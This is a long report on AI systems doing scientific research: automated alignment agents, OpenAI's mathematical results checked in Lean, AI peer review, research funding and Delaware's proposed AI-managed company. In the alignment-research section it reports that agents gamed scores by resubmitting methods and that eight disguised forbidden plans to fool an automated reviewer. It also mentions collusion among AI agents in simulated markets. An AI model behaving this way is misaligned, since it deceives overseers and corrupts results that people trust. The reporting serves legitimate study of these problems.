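The same agents did all the engineering for their experiments. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

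Agents do much better when they quickly receive a score showing whether an experiment has worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train faults out of small language models. The ten faults included deception, leaking private information and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could also read what the others had tried.

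On each benchmark (a standard test), the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of the other scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closes 80% of the first gap and none of the second scores zero, so exploiting a single test gains nothing. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

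For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

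The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. For illustration, if chance variation in scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would appear about 8 points better than it was.

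In a second, fairer comparison, agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. With a score to aim for, they apparently did not need a person's hypothesis. But they were not very adventurous. On the problem of models giving in to users, 98% of their methods followed the same basic approach, which came from the literature.

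A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. The system that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

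King argues that science suits AI because nature does not try to deceive the researcher, unlike the suppliers and customers who tricked the shop agents. But here the research agents themselves cheated, and an organisation that relies on such agents has to guard against that.

### Finding proofs

Mathematicians have an unusually strict way to check proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. After trying an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August it had ten new results with Lean proofs and no unproven steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that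 it had not said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts covers 372 problems or groups of results, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI says its model attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

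The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors, mainly in results without Lean proofs. Three withdrawals are weak evidence about the final error rate, because specialists had had almost no time to read the other results.

Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves is the one mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is an open problem, but the Lean version accidentally defines every odd number as prime. Lean would accept an easy proof, and the original problem would remain open. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

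In September OpenAI published a solution, with Lean code, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who reads the paper to understand the verified argument may therefore be studying a different one. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

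At the end of October, OpenAI announced three more results. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* reports that models produced two of them on 16 and 18 October, with a Lean version of each following a day later. One contradicts a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. The experts examining it include two of the people who first proposed the assumption. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they do not want their participation taken as certification. The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists assess it, so other specialists cannot check it.

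### Analysing the results

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial did worst at judging what their results showed and whether the results were good enough. They could submit drafts to an AI reviewer, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the project. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few ways to detect changed data, found that none worked well and concluded that a model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Both projects ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

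The steady rejections are not enough to show that AI is better at recognising weak research than at fixing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer tended to accept too many papers. On conference papers from 2025, it accepted 52% of those that the conference had rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to diffuse slowly, and the team discloses that its views could have influenced the design. However, when the team repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, the agent made most of the same mistakes, though it found a more realistic dataset. Stronger models may do better, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest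 model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research.

The people in charge can at least see obvious failures like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which AI-produced safety research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. An AI developer that relied on this research would be wrongly confident that its next system was safe. Benchmarks reduce this risk for the faults they cover, but not for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

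### Writing the paper

AI systems write fluent sentences, but their research papers are often hard to follow. Both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15. One grader complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done.

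Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI rubbish and another who found that the ones he had read cited other people's work better. A third said a colleague could not understand a paper about one of his favourite problems. Poor writing matters even when Lean has verified the proof, because mathematicians must understand an argument to use its methods elsewhere.

### AI developers as research organisations

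AI developers have gone furthest in handing research over to AI systems. They have the newest models and plenty of computing power, and they can measure many of their results automatically. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 had used the same type of audit to guide its work, so the result is weak evidence about faults outside those ten.

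Companies' own claims are harder to assess. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page system card, a technical report on the models and their safety tests.

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. In September the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress.

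These two findings are consistent. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. The calculation is rough because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time. Claude's help with work it does not lead would also raise the gain, while time spent on supervision would lower it. The 26% also does not show who decides what to work on. Pistillo and colleagues found that AI developers have delegated execution much more than decisions about direction.

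### How far each step has moved

| Step | Furthest stage with good evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 2 for narrow questions within a theme, 1 for research priorities | Set the theme and select among the ideas |
| Forming hypotheses | 3 where a benchmark scores them | Define what counts as success |
| Experiment or proof | 3 for computer experiments and Lean proofs | Provide the budget, check that formal statements match the problem |
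| Analysis | 3 where a score settles the matter, otherwise 1 or 2 | Judge whether the results answer the question |
| Writing | 2, and closer to 3 in OpenAI's release | Select papers, ask for clearer versions |

These stages describe the leading cases, and most laboratories are probably well behind them. Physical experiments are harder to assign to a stage. Adam and Eve ran theirs at stage 3, but only in narrow fields, and faster software does not shorten the time yeast takes to grow.

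AI research is furthest along in machine learning and mathematics, mainly because results in those fields take little effort to check, as expected from the transfer condition. An unreliable system can still be useful if a program can discard its failures. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on about one problem in eleven. If a specialist needed five days (an invented figure) to judge each of the 4,000 attempts, sorting them would take about 90 years of full-time work.

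Developers can also build better systems when results are easy to check, because they can reward a model in training whenever a proof passes or a score rises. They have no similar way to reward a model for choosing a question worth asking. Research organisations that depend on AI may therefore increasingly choose questions that a machine can score. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. Whoever builds the benchmarks would then, in practice, have much of the control over the research.

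OpenAI's October release comes closest to stage 4, since mathematicians received the proofs from an outside company's model instead of from colleagues. But people at OpenAI decided what to publish, and mathematicians still have to decide which results to accept.

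## Peer review, funding and the scientific record

A mathematician who wants to build on one of OpenAI's proofs needs to know whether anyone competent has checked it. Scientists mostly rely on journals and conferences for such checks, which certify claims through peer review. Research also depends on funders to allocate money and on journals and prizes to direct attention. Universities train researchers, largely by letting them do research, and publishers and archives keep the record, including corrections. When a paper turns out to be wrong or fraudulent, its authors and their employers are accountable.

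AI systems that produce research increase the need for most of this work. As King points out, a million agents generating hypotheses could create a backlog of claims to verify rather than speed up science.

### When judgement-like text becomes cheap

Lovén argues that AI threatens journals, universities and funders because their only product is trusted judgement. A factory doesn't face the same threat, because it can put land or power to another use when one of them becomes cheap. AI can now write, for almost nothing, reviews and rankings that look like competent judgement. Lovén calls these a counterfeit, because nobody has verified what they assert. If readers can't tell them from competent judgement, a journal's acceptance means less, even for papers that deserve it.

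A flood of plausible papers could have a similar effect even if reviewers work as well as before. As an invented example, suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and its reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the others. It publishes 380 papers, of which 63% are sound. If AI adds 2,000 plausible but unsound papers, the journal publishes 780 in total, of which only 31% are sound. The share falls only if the new papers are sound less often than the old ones, which is likely as long as producing a plausible paper takes much less work than checking it.

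Lovén expects four things to become scarce: verified findings, legitimacy, reliable information about how results were produced, and what he calls integration capacity. The last is the amount of judgement a scientific community will let AI take over before it stops trusting the journals and panels that allowed it. AI therefore displaces these institutions only if their audiences accept its output as judgement. He considers integration capacity the tightest limit because better software can't create that acceptance, but he notes that apparently nobody systematically measures it.

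His argument is conceptual and depends on the word "counterfeit". If AI reviews were as reliable as human ones, they would be genuine reviews at a lower price, and journals would face ordinary competition.

### How good AI reviews are

The largest trial was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, ran code to test some of the mathematics, and criticised its own draft. It finished the reviews within a day and cost less than $1 a paper. It gave no scores and replaced no reviewers, so reviewing stayed at stage 1.

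Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and made more technical errors than human reviews did. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

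These ratings measure how useful people found the reviews, not whether the reviews were correct. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer. Authors, whose own papers were at stake, supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, which may have widened the gap in ratings. The team that built the system also ran the survey.

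ICLR, another AI conference, tested a more modest use in 2025, having AI comment on human reviews. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes the randomised experiment, which covered roughly 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received AI comments, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. James Zou, one of the researchers, concludes that AI is good at spotting gaps but that judgement calls still need people.

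Gary King and Steven Worthington argue in a Harvard working paper from October 2026, which Törnberg cites, that AI reviews are better than even the best human peer reviews. In another study, which PulseAugur summarises, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed top human reviewers on some measures, but their reviews showed too little knowledge of subfields. Their criticisms also overlapped heavily, so using three such reviewers may be little better than using one.

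Whether AI reviews are better depends on what a review is for. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) makes this point about measures of quality in general. An editor who wants a list of possible faults will value coverage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than an individual human reviewer did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after controlling for length. The AI reviews also raised many concerns that no human had, and somebody has to check each of those. An editor who can publish only one paper in five needs to know which faults are fatal, and respondents at AAAI-26 listed setting priorities among the weaknesses of AI reviews.

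AI reviewers also disagree with one another. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI systems as main authors and reviewers, had three AI reviewers score each paper. Anand (2026), in *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?*, used AI tools to analyse the 315 submissions. His slides, *Research Analysis*, report that the three reviewers' average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, and that the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart for about half the papers. A conference could subtract a constant from a generous reviewer's scores, but this would not correct for reviewers ranking the papers differently.

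In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and they disagreed about 43 of them. AI therefore doesn't have to be very consistent to match human reviewers. But if a single model reviewed for every conference, a rejected author couldn't get a different reviewer by submitting elsewhere.

### Reviews that people sign but AI writes

Many reviewers already use AI outside official trials. Lovén cites a 2024 estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, later screened about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Outside computer science, Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* contain some AI-generated text. Detectors make mistakes,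 and the three figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

A reviewer who pastes in an AI report keeps formal authority over the review but gives up much of the effective control. The editor thinks a specialist has read the paper and, if two reviewers do this, may mistake the same AI opinion for independent agreement. In this respect the disclosed AI review at AAAI-26 was safer than covert use, because everyone could discount it.

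According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, AI venues generally permit limited use of AI in peer review, while medical journals more often prohibit it, mainly to protect confidential manuscripts. In *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), astronomers supported using AI for language editing and to help reviewers, but strongly opposed fully integrating it into the editorial process. Researchers surveyed by Lemberger and colleagues overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check their own manuscripts before submission. On Lovén's argument, such attitudes would slow the displacement of human institutions for now, though 62% of respondents at AAAI-26 expected AI reviews to be useful in future.

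### More papers on fewer topics

Submissions to the AI conference AAAI roughly doubled in a year, to more than 30,000 for 2026, and the number of committee members it needed nearly tripled, to over 28,000. AI is probably only part of the reason, because submissions to such conferences were already growing quickly before language models could write papers.

The best evidence on how AI affects scientists' output and choice of topics comes from Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, who analysed 41.3 million natural science papers for a 2026 article in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63% with AI adoption, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI may not have caused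 the whole difference in output. Most of the papers predate research agents.

Agents could narrow research further. In one study, about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. Jimenez and colleagues warn that if funders also use AI naively to evaluate proposals, they may reward those that resemble past work. That would put scientists with unusual ideas at a disadvantage, because the AI would be trained on the literature they disagree with.

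Funders have their own reasons to use AI reviewers. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) simulates an agency whose proposals and reviewers both start at 1. If a share *p* of scientists submit more proposals and a share *r* refuse to review, the agency needs AI to supply

(1 + 1.5*p*) − (1 − *r*)

to keep up. If 40% submit more and 20% refuse, the workload is 1.6 and human capacity is 0.8, so AI has to do half the reviewing. In the simulation the public can accept this, object or go to court. The model shows how an agency could drift into relying on AI without ever preferring it, but its behavioural rules are assumptions.

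### Limits on applications, authors and inventors

Some funders have chosen to limit the number of applications instead. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from any one principal investigator, after receiving more than 40 from a single investigator in one round. It also doesn't consider an application the applicant's original work if AI has substantially developed it, and it has barred its reviewers from using generative AI on applications since 2023. The cap is easy to enforce because the NIH only has to count the applications under each investigator's name. However, it would block a scientist's seventh application no matter how careful the scientist is, and it works only while every application needs a human investigator.

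The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, has also become stricter. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking survey and position papers that had not already passed peer review, so it now relies on journals and conferences to filter part of its intake. In 2026 arXiv announced sanctions for authors who submit unchecked AI errors, such as references to papers that don't exist. Checking that a reference supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists.

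Publishers broadly agree that AI can't be an author, because an author must take responsibility for the work. Similarly, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an inventor must be a person under patent law, and the US patent office applies the same rule. King points out that a valuable invention with no identifiable human idea behind it might therefore be hard to patent, and that companies may credit employees with inventions made mostly by AI.

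These rules determine who answers for a result, but not how much that person did or understood. Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, but Jimenez and colleagues consider this requirement impossible to enforce. A principal investigator could put her name to forty machine-written papers a year and meet every formal requirement without having time to read them. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, proposes restoring some of the effort that used to limit submissions, and in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* he half-seriously suggests a print-only journal.

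### Redesigning journals around verification

Lovén would keep the human institutions but change what they certify. Journals would state whether somebody has rerun a paper's calculations, as well as whether reviewers found it persuasive. AI could do most of the checking of individual claims, such as whether the numbers agree and the code runs. People would judge whether the result holds and whether the question made sense. Each paper would carry a label showing the level of checking it had passed and a record of the models, data and human decisions behind it.

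A label is only as reliable as the checking behind it. When researchers tested articles with an open-data badge in one journal issue, they could fully reproduce only one in fourteen. Lovén also warns against letting authors pay their certifiers. He points to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and overrated complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He wants funders to pay for verification and to audit the verifiers.

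The main obstacle is the labour of repeating experiments. An AI review at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar, but repeating an experiment can cost as much as the original, and researchers advance their careers more by producing new results than by checking old ones. Journals have overcome similar reluctance before. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new clinical trials only if the researchers had registered them in advance, and registration became normal after the rule took effect in 2005. However, registering a trial is much cheaper than repeating one.

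### Research councils run by machines

King proposes virtual research councils, AI systems that would distribute computing, laboratory time and replication effort among competing projects. People would authorise the goals, and the councils would weigh each project's chance of success, importance, cost and risk. They would also reserve resources for speculative work and neglected problems. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly expects that AI scientists will need resources allocated at machine speed, with human oversight where necessary, but warns that old funding biases may persist in the data these systems learn from.

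One company has built a small version, called Research City. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes how a few hundred AI principal investigators compete there for computing credit and direct other agents, some ten thousand in all. A human "mayor" issues calls for proposals, each with a budget, but assigns no tasks. Three AI judges score each proposal for method, value and boldness, and the best ones receive grants. The agents submitted about 150 proposals, and nobody had to intervene between the opening of a call and the first reports. Funding decisions within a call were therefore at stage 3.

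The agents were told only to improve the training of language models, and they converged on building large models from smaller trained ones. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, but other groups that tested the claim disagree, and no outside reviewer has assessed the papers. Asaria and colleagues built the system themselves and have not yet compared it with other ways of organising agents on the same budget. The system also already has the NIH's problem, since one small call attracted almost a hundred proposals.

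The mayor chose the first direction, but he wrote each later call in response to the agents' papers, so the calls became increasingly specific. A human funder in his position keeps the budget and the right to say no, but the agents increasingly determine which questions look worth funding.

### Venues for machine authors

Other projects create separate venues for AI-generated papers. Agents4Science was a single conference, with human co-authors and some human reviewers. aiXiv's developers propose a permanent platform where human and AI scientists would submit proposals and papers, review them and revise them in rounds. In *AI agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*, ClawReview's builder presents a platform where agents publish papers and review one another's, so that the public can follow what agents can do. Separate venues keep AI-generated papers out of the queue for human reviewers.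 But if AI both writes and accepts a paper, human scientists can learn little from its acceptance until someone compares the AI reviewers' verdicts with independent checks.

Törnberg argues that giving agents the roles of author and reviewer isn't enough, because the rules of human science assume that papers take effort and that researchers have reputations to lose. He proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents.

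| Principle | Problem | Rule for machine science |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents submit papers and leave reviewing to others | Operators must review in order to publish |
| Accountable authority | Editors may favour certain operators | Editors' powers depend on their record, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Journals reject sound but unexciting results | Soundness decides publication, significance affects only ranking |
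| Independent perspectives | Copies of one model share mistakes | Reviewers come from different operators and models, and judge before seeing other verdicts |
| Criticism and correction | Later papers build on errors | Replications earn rewards, and corrections link to papers that relied on the error |
| Human direction | Agents may pursue goals that nobody legitimately chose | People set priorities and acceptable risks, agents choose methods |
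| Adaptation | Participants learn to exploit the rules | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, puts the first five into practice. Its evaluate-to-publish system gives operators credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and each submission uses credits in proportion to the evaluation it needs. Suppose a paper needs three reviews and one editorial decision, each worth one credit. An operator who submits 500 papers would then have to supply 2,000 evaluations. Reviewing capacity therefore grows with submissions, whereas the NIH's cap limits submissions. The obligation falls on the operator, a person or organisation, because an agent could escape it by being copied or replaced.

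It is easier to guarantee the number of reviews with credits than their quality. An agent can produce 2,000 superficial reviews almost as easily as 500 papers, and operators could agree to approve each other's work. Törnberg acknowledges both risks and suggests reviewing the reviews, but that uses up some of the capacity the credits were meant to create. Checking the quality of the reviews would require human experts or papers with planted errors.

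Törnberg declares that he designed and runs MoltJournal. He proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, but reports no results, so the credit system is untested. Some evidence supports his broader claim that rules matter. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion among AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. Rules are harder to enforce on reviewers than on sellers, because a deliberately lenient review looks much like an honest mistake.

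### Certifier, setter of goals, or bypassed

Scientific bodies could end up certifying machine research, setting its goals, or being bypassed. They are most likely to be bypassed where users can test a result themselves. An AI developer that reads about a method for cutting its computing by 30% can try it on a small model, so it doesn't need a journal to review the method. Mathematicians with a proof checked in Lean need reviewers less than before, though they still need someone to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lorig (2026) proposes replacing journals with a single venue, but accepts that he has to answer the objection that readers would lose the signal that certification provides.

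That loss would matter most to people who can't check the evidence themselves. A doctor can't repeat a drug trial before treating a patient, and a minister can't rerun a climate model. They need a body that has examined the evidence, has no stake in the result and can be held responsible if it was careless. Certification is therefore the most promising role for journals and learned societies, provided they do the verification that Lovén describes. Adding AI reviews to a journal's present procedure would not be enough, because readers could get such reviews themselves for a dollar.

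Public funders have a stronger claim to set goals, because they spend public money and answer to governments for it. But they can influence only the research they fund. OpenAI, for example, attempted some 4,000 mathematical problems without needing a grant or a research council's approval. King suggests that funders treat computing and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes, which would give them a say in more machine research. Research City suggests that funders would also need staff who can think of questions the agents haven't proposed.

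Both positions depend on people who can tell good research from bad, and universities train them mostly through routine work. King worries that a researcher who has never analysed raw data may not notice when an automated analysis is misleading. A laboratory that gives routine work to AI saves money at once, but the resulting shortage of competent reviewers appears perhaps fifteen years later and affects everyone. Universities could still have students do some analyses by hand, but a laboratory that competes for grants on its output has little reason to be the first to slow down.

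## Company law for businesses without human managers

An AI agent can run a shop or write a research paper, but it cannot own the shop's stock or sue a customer who doesn't pay. It lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name, so Andon Labs, rather than its agents, signed the leases and employed the staff in San Francisco and Stockholm. Companies do have legal personality, so an AI-based organisation can gain these capacities by operating through a company. The outer route therefore depends on whether the law lets a company operate without human managers, and on who pays when such a company does harm.

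### What existing law already allows

Company law generally bars software from serving on corporate boards. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human. Germany has the same rule for the management board of a stock corporation. British law allows companies to serve as directors but requires at least one human on each board.

The limited liability company (LLC), a common American form, is much more flexible. Its owners, called members, lose at most what they put in if the company can't pay for the harm it does. They can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Starting in 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern used this freedom to show how an LLC might end up controlled by software. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program determines.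 She transfers the program and its computers to the company, then resigns. The company could still own a warehouse and sue a tenant, and the program would determine when it did so.

Her resignation is the doubtful step. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the act's list of rules that agreements cannot change. He also suggested avoiding the rule by making two LLCs each other's only member. Matthew Scherer, a legal scholar, objected in 2018 that Bayern was reading the statutes far too literally. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought the method would work but considered it dangerous. He warned that criminals could use such companies and that states competing for company fees would be slow to stop them.

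The founder doesn't have to resign, however. If she remains the member and never intervenes, the program has effective control and she keeps only formal authority. An ordinary LLC is enough for this, but a court might treat the program as her tool or agent and hold her liable for what it did.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that prevent courts from treating AI as a legal person. These laws may do little to stop Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and a program only determines its actions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and bar AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

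### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering the opposite course. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail and that autonomous businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law in AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They propose a separate legal form for these businesses, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and want to test it in a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms operate under special rules and supervision for a limited time.

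*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a Delaware General Assembly draft bill of June 2026, requires an AIC to have exactly one member, who supplies the capital, and an AI agent as its manager. If the company loses its manager, the member has to run it and appoint another agent within 30 days. One AIC can't be the member of another, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's circular ownership. The manager must keep a signed record of each of its actions. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

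A company that wants to join the sandbox would apply to a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the other members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the head of the state's AI Commission, four people appointed by the governor and two appointed by the Secretary of State. The applicant would list the Delaware rules from which it wants an exemption and swear that it can switch its agent off. The agency in charge of each rule could refuse the exemption. The committee would normally decide within 30 days, and nobody could appeal against its decision. The sandbox would last 30 months and each test at most 24. The Secretary of State could suspend a test at once and order the AIC to dissolve.

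Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, and when the test will end. It may deal only with other organisations, not with individuals. Andon Labs' gift shop and café therefore could not take part, but an AI-based purchasing service for pump makers could.

The draft also covers legal claims that depend on knowledge or intent, which a company with no people in it might otherwise escape. To prove fraud, for example, a victim usually has to show that somebody knew a statement was false. Suppose an AIC sells 500 refurbished valves as new, and its purchase records show where they came from. The draft presumes that the company knew this, because its agent had the information, and that the agent intended any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen.

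The main attraction for owners is the liability shield. As long as the AIC had adequate capital when it acted, nobody can make the member pay on the ground that the company was her instrument or agent. This removes the uncertainty an LLC member faces when she lets software run her company. An AIC member remains liable if she used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business outside its stated purpose when she knew or should have known it was doing so.

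Some protections that supporters describe are missing from the June text. *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes coded limits that the AI must check before it acts. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped oversee the drafting, says an attorney would review the logs. Both requirements may come from a later version or from rules that the committee would adopt.

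### Objections to the Delaware draft

At the end of October 2026, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Lawmakers expect to take up the draft when they return in January 2027.

On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House of Representatives' main investigative committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the proposal. He feared that it would protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, he also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests shape the rules to lock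 out competitors. He asked for all documents since January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer, a Democrat, dismissed the timing as electioneering.

The concern about capture has some basis. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework, and the state would not tell WHYY what agreements it had with the company. Delaware Public Media found a $10,000 consulting payment in September. Griffith says the subcommittee that examined the idea worked separately from the Secretary of State and had no part in choosing vendors.

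The Secretary of State also has a financial motive. More than two million companies are legally based in Delaware and bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have begun to lure some of them away. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez telling the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". She would also chair the committee that admits AICs and sets the minimum capital they need. The administration would have seven of the committee's ten votes: her own, her two appointees' and the governor's four appointees'. This resembles the competition between states for fees that LoPucki warned about, although a cautious official could use the same powers to admit hardly any AICs.

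Legal scholars mainly question the liability shield. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY in *'Not putting brakes on'* that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC a solution in search of a problem. According to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, Andrew Baker of the University of California expects the shield to be too generous and says nobody has properly justified it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, by contrast thinks it would be irresponsible for the leading state in company law to ignore the subject.

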